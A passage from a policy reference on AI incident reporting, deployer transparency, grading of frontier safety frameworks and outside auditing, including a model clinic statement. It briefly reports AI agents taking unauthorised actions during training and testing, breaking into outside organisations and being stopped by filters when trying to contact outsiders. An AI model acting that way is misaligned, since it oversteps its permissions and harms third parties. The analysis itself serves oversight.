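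The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. It argues that very broad definitions could bury important reports under unimportant ones, and that voluntary channels suit less serious events better. This is a fair concern. Hypothetically, if ten developers each ran a million agent tasks a month, and a filter blocked an agent from contacting an outsider in one of every 10,000 tasks, each developer would have 100 near misses a month. A regulator would receive 1,000 reports a month, or more than 30 a day.

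But a regulator doesn't need 1,000 reports. Each developer could send a monthly table that counts near misses by type, and write a full report only when the behaviour is new or when the last working safeguard stopped it. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, with periodic reports that companies may aggregate and anonymise. They would decide what companies report based on how much it is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They also think the category can be wide where the reporting duty is light, as it is in all three states, and that lawmakers should reserve narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

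Hennis points out that the EU code doesn't require companies to report near misses, but does require them to consider near misses when they identify risks. A near miss can also oblige a company to reassess its framework or update a Model Report, so the AI Office may eventually learn about it from a changed document.

The evidence so far suggests that the American reporting thresholds are too high. AI agents broke into several outside organisations in 2026, and California's rules did not clearly require a report on any of the break-ins. The state could lower its threshold considerably without sending officials more reports than they could read.

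### Legal exposure and safe harbours

A candid incident report shows what a company's engineers knew and when. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want that information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report late, vaguely or not at all.

The penalties for not reporting are a weak deterrent. California's penalty cap of $1 million per violation also applies when a large developer fails to report, according to the law firm Goodwin. A company that expects a candid report to lead to lawsuits costing more than that might decide not to report, especially if it doubts that anyone will find out.

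Some researchers therefore propose safe harbours, which protect a company from certain legal consequences if it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements.

The main objection is that a safe harbour could leave victims to pay for the damage, depending on what it covers. A narrow version would only stop others from using the report as evidence. The hacked firm could still sue and prove its case from its own logs. A broader version would also reduce the government's fines for the incident, which costs the public something but doesn't affect the hacked firm's claim. A version that blocked the firm's lawsuit would go too far, because the firm never agreed to the test that harmed it. Any version should exclude companies that report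 late or leave out important facts, or it would reward the conduct it is meant to prevent.

It is also unclear how much legal risk companies face. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted without orders. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for these break-ins. If they are right, fear of prosecution is a poor reason not to report, though civil lawsuits and EU fines could still be expensive. OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows that, even without a safe harbour, a company will sometimes report more than it clearly has to, but press coverage of OpenAI's silence about that episode had already embarrassed it.

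### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies themselves, the victims and government testers, rather than through mandatory reporting. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
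3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reporting by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates most of these, from the evaluation in which it began to OpenAI's undated list of fixes.

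The second recommendation may need less new law in the United States than in Europe. The American definition doesn't exclude internal use, and California's form already includes a question about it. The obstacle there is the requirement for harm or materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, lawmakers or a court may have to settle whether the rules cover tests at all.

New York could probably act on the last recommendation fastest. Its new office can make rules requiring follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk, so it could ask a developer for a list of fixes and then ask again once the deadlines have passed. Lowering the threshold for the first report would probably take new legislation, since the definition is in the statute.

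## What should companies and public bodies that use AI publish?

Most reporting laws for AI incidents apply to the companies that train the models, and they cover little of what happens after another organisation connects a model to its own systems. That organisation, the deployer, chooses the task, supplies the data and decides what the system may do without human approval. Deployers usually have to publish much less than frontier developers, even though patients, customers and benefit claimants mostly deal with the deployer.

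### What only the deployer knows

Suppose two hospitals buy the same model. One uses it to summarise notes for doctors, who can compare each summary with the original. The other lets it move appointments and send text messages without anyone checking. Both hospitals could cite the same system card, but only at the second could the model cancel an operation or text a diagnosis to the wrong number.

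To judge such risks, a patient needs to know what the system is for, which data it handles, what it is allowed to do and whom it affects. The developer may know none of this, especially if the hospital bought the model through a reseller.

Deployers also have evidence that developers lack. Parnes points out that developers can see which actions their agents requested, but only the organisation that owns the receiving system can see what those requests did. A developer's transcript might show that an agent asked to cancel an appointment, while the hospital's booking system shows that the request cancelled a whole day's list. He therefore wants deployers to publish their own near misses. Few will volunteer to do so while their competitors publish nothing, but a public body could go first.

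Deployers need a record of their AI systems' permissions before they can publish them. According to The National Law Review, NIST urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, agents, access keys and datasets, and of the permissions held by AI features inside other software. Those permissions are easy to miss because an update to an office program can add an AI feature that nobody in the organisation chose.

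### Which duties produce a public document

The table covers the main duties in the EU, the US and the UK. Only some of them give the public anything to read.

| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: register the use of a high-risk system | Public bodies | Anyone, with exceptions such as policing and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| EU: assess the effects on fundamental rights | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | The national authority | 2 December 2027 |
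| EU: report serious incidents | Deployers of high-risk systems | The supplier and the national authority | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU: label deepfakes and some AI-written text | Deployers that publish them | Anyone who sees the content | 2 August 2026 |
| US: describe cyber risk management | Listed companies | Anyone, in the annual report | December 2023 |
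| US: disclose material cyber incidents | Listed companies | Anyone, within four business days | December 2023 |
| UK: publish an algorithmic transparency record | Central government | Anyone | 2024 |

The EU AI Act's main rules for deployers concern high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices. An agent that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk, but a system that ranks emergency patients would be.

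The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these rules by 16 months for the listed uses and set a later date for regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems for the listed uses already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A private hospital that installs an existing triage system in 2027 could use it for years without having to follow the rules.

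Once the rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider (the company that supplies the system under its own name), then the importer or distributor and the national authority, but the public doesn't see these reports. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer that can't reach the provider must follow the provider's own reporting rules. A hospital should therefore have an emergency number for its supplier. A deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think that even correct use creates a serious risk.

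The fundamental-rights impact assessment is closer to what a patient would want to read. Before first use, the deployer describes how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It also explains who oversees the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the authority using a questionnaire that the AI Office must design.

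The Act doesn't require the deployer to publish the assessment. Under the Act's original annex on registration, a public body's entry in the EU database includes a summary of the findings. A private hospital that provides public services must carry out the same assessment but doesn't have to register its use of the AI system, so its patients may never see even a summary.

The Act also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on the provider's existing assessment. This saves work, but the provider doesn't know the hospital's patients or permissions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows a deployer to refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. That is sensible as long as readers can understand the summary on its own.

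Some information must go directly to the people affected. Deployers of systems for the listed uses must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of older systems until December to mark generated content, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, advises that this delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. On that advice, an AI booking agent that answers the phone should already be telling callers that it is AI.

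The UK has no comparable statute for deployers, but government policy requires central departments to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template for describing algorithmic tools. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. The government publishes each record on its website. A record gives a short plain-language description of the tool, followed by details of who is responsible for it, how it works, which data it uses, how humans are involved and what risks the department has found. Local councils can use the template but don't have to. For a ministry that puts a model in its tax office, this is the best existing format because it covers how the tool is used as well as the technology.

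The US securities rules, by contrast, are meant to protect investors. In its annual report, a listed company has to describe how it assesses and manages material cyber risks, how it oversees the risks from outside suppliers, and what its board and managers do. If it judges a cyber incident to be material, it has to disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely effects within four business days of that judgement, rather than of the incident itself. It may not delay the judgement unreasonably.

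"Material" means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. An agent that exposed 5,000 patients' records could seriously harm those patients without mattering much to a large hospital chain's shareholders. The rules also cover only unauthorised events that endanger information or computer systems. If an agent uses access that the hospital gave it and books 300 people into the wrong clinics, it's debatable whether the event counts.

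Another planned US rule would require reports to the government instead of the public. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes a CISA regulation that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA had not decided which organisations the regulation would cover.

### What a deployer needs from its supplier

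A deployer's statement can become false without the deployer knowing. Suppose a clinic's booking agent handles 100 calls a day, and the clinic has published an error rate from its own tests. The supplier switches to a new model on 2 November but doesn't tell the clinic until 23 November. For those three weeks, the published rate applied to a model the clinic no longer used, and 2,100 callers spoke to one it had never tested. The contract therefore needs to require notice before a version change, with enough time to repeat the test.

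Incident notices need a deadline at every step between the developer and the public. If the developer has 72 hours to tell a reseller, the reseller has 72 hours to tell the clinic, and the clinic promises to tell patients within 24 hours, patients might wait a week even though everyone met their deadline. A clinic that publishes a 24-hour deadline should also state when the 24 hours start and how long its supplier may take to notify it.

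Logs are often missing altogether. In his slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul wrote that customers lack records of prompts and responses, model versions and agents' decisions. He added, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Workshop participants also discussed the conflict between keeping such records and protecting privacy but, judging by MeriTalk's account, did not resolve it.

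A reasonable minimum is to keep a record of each action the agent takes for at least six months, the period the EU Act sets for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. According to Parnes, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, which would have left the victim six days to find and save the evidence. Keeping them for six months would have left more than three months.

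ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control some of the technical records or the ability to fix a fault, and that purchasing channels can limit what a customer learns during an incident. Workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification clauses, commitments to preserve evidence and clear lines of communication.

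Security documents from the supplier also go out of date. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* notes that buyers routinely accept SOC 2 reports and security test summaries that are months or years old by the time they sign. It draws on recent NIST guidance for better questions for buyers to ask, such as whether the vendor keeps a current inventory of its systems and tracks changes to them. A deployer that publicly cites a supplier's audit should give its date.

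A small clinic can't dictate terms to a frontier developer. It may get better terms by buying through a hospital group or public purchasing body, or by using standard terms. The AI Act allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms for providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and much of that text might suit deployers too. If the clinic still can't get a commitment, it can say so publicly, for example "Our supplier does not tell us before it changes the model." This is unflattering, but it is more useful to patients than publishing nothing.

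### Organisations that never chose the agent

Some of the organisations most affected by the 2026 incidents had no contract with the developer, or weren't using its agent when it reached them. Parnes's main criticism of the federal practices of October 2026 is that they are written for the wrong readers, mainly organisations that train or test agents. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

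He also points out that the practices cover monitoring of the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not of the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to get into someone else's system. A developer following the practices need only cancel the stolen credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

Parnes's company could sell services to such victims, and the estimate that the true number of cases exceeds 80 is his own. But the gaps he describes are real. NIST expects to do more, but the later phases it has mentioned may still concern the training and evaluation of agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

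These voluntary practices do cover victims, since developers are meant to notify them and share transcripts, as National Law Review describes. A transcript may be more useful to a victim than a chapter of advice. But a developer can notify only victims it knows about and can reach. Parnes partly concedes this by advising organisations to make themselves easy for developers to find.

CISA, one of the three agencies behind the practices, learned this from its own mistake. In May 2026 a security researcher found keys to its cloud systems in a public code repository. He sent nine emails that nobody answered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter called, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA now advises organisations to publish reporting instructions in several prominent places. It and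 four allied agencies also recommend keeping security reports separate from customer support and acknowledging them within two or three business days. That is reasonable for a software flaw but far too long when an AI agent is still inside a network.

Even an organisation that uses no AI should publish a security contact that someone monitors. Its response plan should also cover an intrusion that turns out to be a supplier's test. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has a self-check with questions about whom the organisation would call in that case, what it would request and what it would owe its own customers.

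### A model statement for a clinic

The statement below is for an invented clinic whose AI agent books appointments. It fits on one page and would take little effort to write, but several lines depend on the supplier's contract. The clinic does not let the agent decide who needs urgent care, partly because an error would be much more serious and partly because such a system could count as high-risk in the EU. The 1.5% error rate comes from six mistakes in 400 test calls. By the method used earlier for the sandbox tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

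| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use | Since 1 September 2026, an AI agent has answered our phone line and booked, moved or cancelled appointments. It tells you that it is an AI. You can ask for a receptionist at any time, and this will not delay your appointment. |
| Limits | The agent does not give medical advice or decide how urgent your problem is. If you describe symptoms, it passes the call to our staff. When we are closed, it gives you the emergency number. |
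| Permissions | It can read and change our appointment calendar, see your name, date of birth and phone number, and text you from our number. It cannot open medical notes, prescriptions or payments, or browse the internet. |
| Main risks | It may book the wrong time or doctor, reveal one patient's appointment to another, or miss signs of an emergency. It made a booking error in 6 of 400 test calls in November, so the true rate could be about 3 in 100. We tested emergencies separately: it passed on all 60 calls, which is too few to rule out a failure. |
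| Human oversight | A receptionist checks every cancellation the same day and listens to 40 recorded calls a week. Any receptionist can switch the agent off without asking a manager, and staff then answer the phone. |
| Records | We keep call recordings and a log of the agent's actions for six months. Our supplier deletes its copies after 30 days and may not train models on them. |
| Changes | Our supplier must give us 14 days' notice before it changes the model. We repeat the tests before accepting the change, and we update this page. |
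| Incidents so far | On 14 October the agent gave a caller the appointment time of another patient with the same name. We told both patients that day, and the agent now asks for a date of birth. Staff have also reversed 11 wrong cancellations before the patients noticed. |
| Notice period | Our supplier must tell us within 24 hours if it suspects an incident that affects us. We will tell you within 24 hours of learning that an incident has affected you, even if we don't yet know the cause. |
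| Contact | To report a problem with the agent, or an attack on our systems, call our incident line at any hour. A person will answer within 15 minutes. The number is on our home page and at reception. |
| Responsibility | The practice manager approved this use on 24 August 2026 and reviews it every three months. We last updated this page on 1 December 2026. |

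## How complete are the published documents, and how can their claims be checked?

Readers need to know whether a document covers what it should and whether its claims are true. Researchers have studied completeness much more than truth, because they can grade a document without the company's help. A patient can check part of the clinic's statement by phoning and asking for a receptionist, but few claims in a frontier developer's documents are so easy to test.

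### Four sets of grades

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored twelve companies' frontier AI frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices more broadly, with grades from a panel of seven experts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford, scores what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had kept the promises they began making in July 2023.

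| Study | Date | Companies | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | 12 | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100% | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026, with evidence to 3 June | 9 | 37 indicators in six subjects, graded A to F | C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |
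| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | December 2025 | 13 | 100 indicators | Average 40 out of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025, with evidence to 31 December 2024 | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average about 54%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |

The scales aren't comparable. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding benchmark, and they describe low scores as natural for such a young field. They also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting existing practices.

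AI companies could improve more by copying the best available practice in governance than in risk analysis. For governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the median score was 20% and the best available practice scored 75%. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies can borrow, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure the chance that a model causes a catastrophe.

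Two cautions apply to these scores. The study acknowledges that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The Stanford average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year in which the researchers changed the original indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several became harder to meet. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. If those four had averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49. New entrants can't explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, though stricter indicators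 may explain part of it.

### Weight security, where eleven companies scored zero

In the White House study, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The researchers checked whether each company had published evidence of cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

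Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five got full marks. Those five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish any on this subject. Some had little to protect because they mostly build products on other companies' models. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

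Still, a company with nothing to hide could have described its access rules, and five companies did publish something without obvious harm. The evidence is also old, ending a year before California's law took effect and 17 months before OpenAI published the security section examined earlier in this reference. Repeating the study today would probably produce higher scores on weight security, at least for companies that the new laws cover.

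### The gaps that recur

The documents most consistently lack numbers. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read sets an acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Companies instead refer to "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. The Future of Life Institute recommends measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

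Independent checks are also scarce. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. However, G42 committed to annual outside audits, and Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, though only of whether it had followed its procedures.

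Published frameworks often don't make clear who can stop a release. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which body at the company could halt deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's framework is clearer, but the company's leaders can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

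Few companies look for risks they haven't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. This is one of the harder gaps to spot, because a framework with detailed sections on weapons and hacking looks thorough.

Companies have weakened their promises. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" as the baseline and gives no multiple. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

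Changing a framework can be reasonable, since the first version may have been badly calibrated. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment, it published long explanations that readers could at least dispute. California now requires a justification for material changes, which should make unexplained changes rarer.

### What a grade leaves out

Graders score a framework's text, so they can underrate a careful company that publishes little or overrate a careless one with good writers. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in its draft framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

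They also warn that their criteria test whether a process exists, not whether it works. A company could get credit for defining a danger threshold so high that no danger would reach it. A promise of outside audits earns points even if the auditors turn out to be inexperienced or too close to the company.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities. These smaller or less advanced developers may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. Or they may find it easy to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to require them to follow through.

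Different graders also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute, which also looks at research, testing and conduct, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Even yes-or-no questions require judgement. The two people who scored the White House commitments initially agreed on 363 of 480 answers (76%).

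Customers can therefore use these grades to find missing subjects, but a difference of a few points is a poor reason to choose one supplier over another. In the 2026 index, Anthropic's highest grade was a B+ for information sharing and its lowest was a D+ for "existential safety". Readers who judge a company by its openness may overestimate how well it has prepared for the worst outcomes.

### Five ways to check one claim

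Suppose a developer publishes the claim that two people must approve every access to the weights of an unreleased model. A grader would probably score the claim well because it is specific, but somebody would have to look inside the company to find out whether it is true.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | Whether an attack from an agreed starting point reaches the weights | Other routes, and anything that changes after the test |
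| Auditor with confidential access | Approval records, system settings and staff interviews | Access that never entered the records |
| Evaluator placed inside the company | How staff work from week to week, including in emergencies | Teams and systems that the company keeps closed |
| Employee | The shortcut that everybody uses and nobody writes down | Whether other teams do the same |
| Regulator or court | Emails and records that it can order the company to hand over | What is happening now, since cases usually start after something has gone wrong |

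Most outside testers of AI companies test models, which doesn't show them who approves access to the weights. Their independence can also be limited, as when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten days under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence what testers examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Testers' reports should therefore state who controlled what was tested, when it was tested and what was published.

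An evaluator working inside the company can follow up on what a tester sees only once. The nearest precedent is the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

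These pledges will be worth more if the companies publish the terms. An evaluator who needs permission for each meeting, or whom the company can send home at any time, may learn little more than a visitor. Evaluators who work in the same office for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass their colleagues. Fixed-term appointments, rotation and a right to publish without approval would reduce both problems.

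Employees know the most about a company's practices and have the most to lose by speaking up. California protects staff who report violations if they manage catastrophic risks, but that may not include an engineer who notices two colleagues sharing one approval password, so company policy still matters. Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's and G42's scored highest on this point, with 90% each. Both allow anonymous reports, and Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

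A company's whistleblowing practices can also fall short of its policy. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Outsiders can learn more from how a company has treated people who spoke out than from its policy.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

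Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't produce justified trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Investors face the same problem with a company's accounts, so they rely on auditors who see the books and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI developers.

One definition of frontier AI auditing is rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, checking claims isn't enough. If a company truthfully reports that only one engineer guards its model weights, an audit should confirm the report and still find the security inadequate.

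Audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- information security, including theft of a model or of user data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. A model that passes every test can still cause harm if the company runs it internally with too much access or lets someone copy it.

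The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

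At the two highest levels, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. In the weights example, an AAL-1 auditor might check a sample of the approval records the developer supplied. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that no unrecorded copy existed on any machine the developer hadn't mentioned. METR's investigators faced a smaller version of this problem when they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the missing transcripts contained no critical steps.

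Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would get periodic reviews, and a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review.

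If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to revoke accreditation.

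Deep access creates a security risk, since every auditor who can see how a company protects its weights is another insider. The proposal suggests having a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, and using AI to summarise material that the company can't share directly. These summaries would need care, because an AI summary missed a deception during the Hugging Face investigation, and a summary made by the company's own model would be a poor check on the company.

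Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They have an interest in the market they want governments to create, though this doesn't make them wrong, and few other people know the subject as well. Most of the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

### Where audits stand

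Illinois requires audits from 2028, and how much they help will depend on how far auditors go beyond checking that a company followed its own framework. Anthropic's earlier outside reviews checked only that, so a reviewer could have found full compliance without judging whether the required steps kept anyone safe.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register could help a hospital check that an auditor exists and is accountable to someone, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that the auditor is competent.

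President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord addresses gaps in the signatories' frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues read them, none scored above 25% on internal audit, and only OpenAI's scored above 25% on a board committee for risk. A signatory could show it has kept its word by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the date of the first report. The accord has no penalties, but California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a signatory that falsely claims to have an independent auditor.

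### SolarWinds: a security statement in court

The best-known case of a regulator challenging a published security statement as false involves SolarWinds, a US supplier of network management software. The "Security Statement" on its website described the company's password policies, access controls, secure software development practices and use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

In 2020, SolarWinds discovered that attackers had put malicious code into an update of its main product, Orion, which gave them potential access to thousands of customers. Many investigators attribute the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for allegedly overstating the company's security and understating known risks. It was the SEC's first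 cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "corporate puffery", claims too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's claims about the company's disclosures after the attack, because SolarWinds was still investigating at the time and the SEC was judging it with hindsight.

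The claims about the Security Statement survived only where they concerned access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but anyone could read it, so the judge counted it as part of the information available to investors. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* quotes his view that these passages, "as pled, were materially misleading by a wide margin". The words "as pled" matter because a judge at that stage assumes that the regulator's factual allegations are true.

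Many of the SEC's allegations about SolarWinds' published security statement didn't hold up. In a 2025 joint statement of facts, the SEC agreed that during the relevant period SolarWinds had given staff access according to their roles, enforced complex passwords, tested its products and used the NIST framework. At trial, the SEC would also have had to prove that the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, had acted knowingly, recklessly or negligently to deceive investors. That would have been hard, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, because Brown hadn't drafted the security statement and the company published it nearly a year before it had any public investors.

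The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on other cases.

No court ever found that the Security Statement was false. The 2024 ruling still matters to AI companies because it shows how an ordinary web page can become evidence. It also suggests that specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. In OpenAI's security section, "tightly managed" access would probably count as puffery, while the claim that several people must approve access to weights is specific enough for a court to test. Like California's penalties, the ruling may encourage companies to write vaguer statements,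 which would leave readers with fewer claims they can check.

Companies do better to keep evidence for each specific claim, such as the settings, logs and test results from the day of publication, and to change the claim when the practice changes. Tannenbaum and colleagues similarly advise companies to tie their public statements to verified technical facts. SolarWinds eventually benefited from having followed the practices it described.

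More than one party could take legal action against an AI developer. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta still answer to the SEC, and investors and customers can sue them too. California's law also covers unlisted developers, and the state's Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone misled an investor. But the law has a good-faith exemption, so the state may have the same difficulty as the SEC if a company's records mostly support what it wrote.

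The case also worried security staff, because their notes about weaknesses could end up in a complaint against them. If engineers respond by writing less down, the company will find it harder to fix its problems, and an auditor will have fewer records to compare with its public claims. Protecting honest internal reports would help with both, as long as it doesn't protect a company that knew its published statement was false.

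## Does publishing these documents make AI safer?

A complete and accurate document can tell readers something new about an AI system, but it reduces harm only if someone then acts differently. A patient may read that a clinic's booking agent got 1.5% of its test bookings wrong, but the agent will go on making mistakes unless the clinic improves it. There is decent evidence that some AI documents inform readers, but the evidence that publishing them reduces harm is limited and comes mostly from other industries.

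### Four ways publication could help

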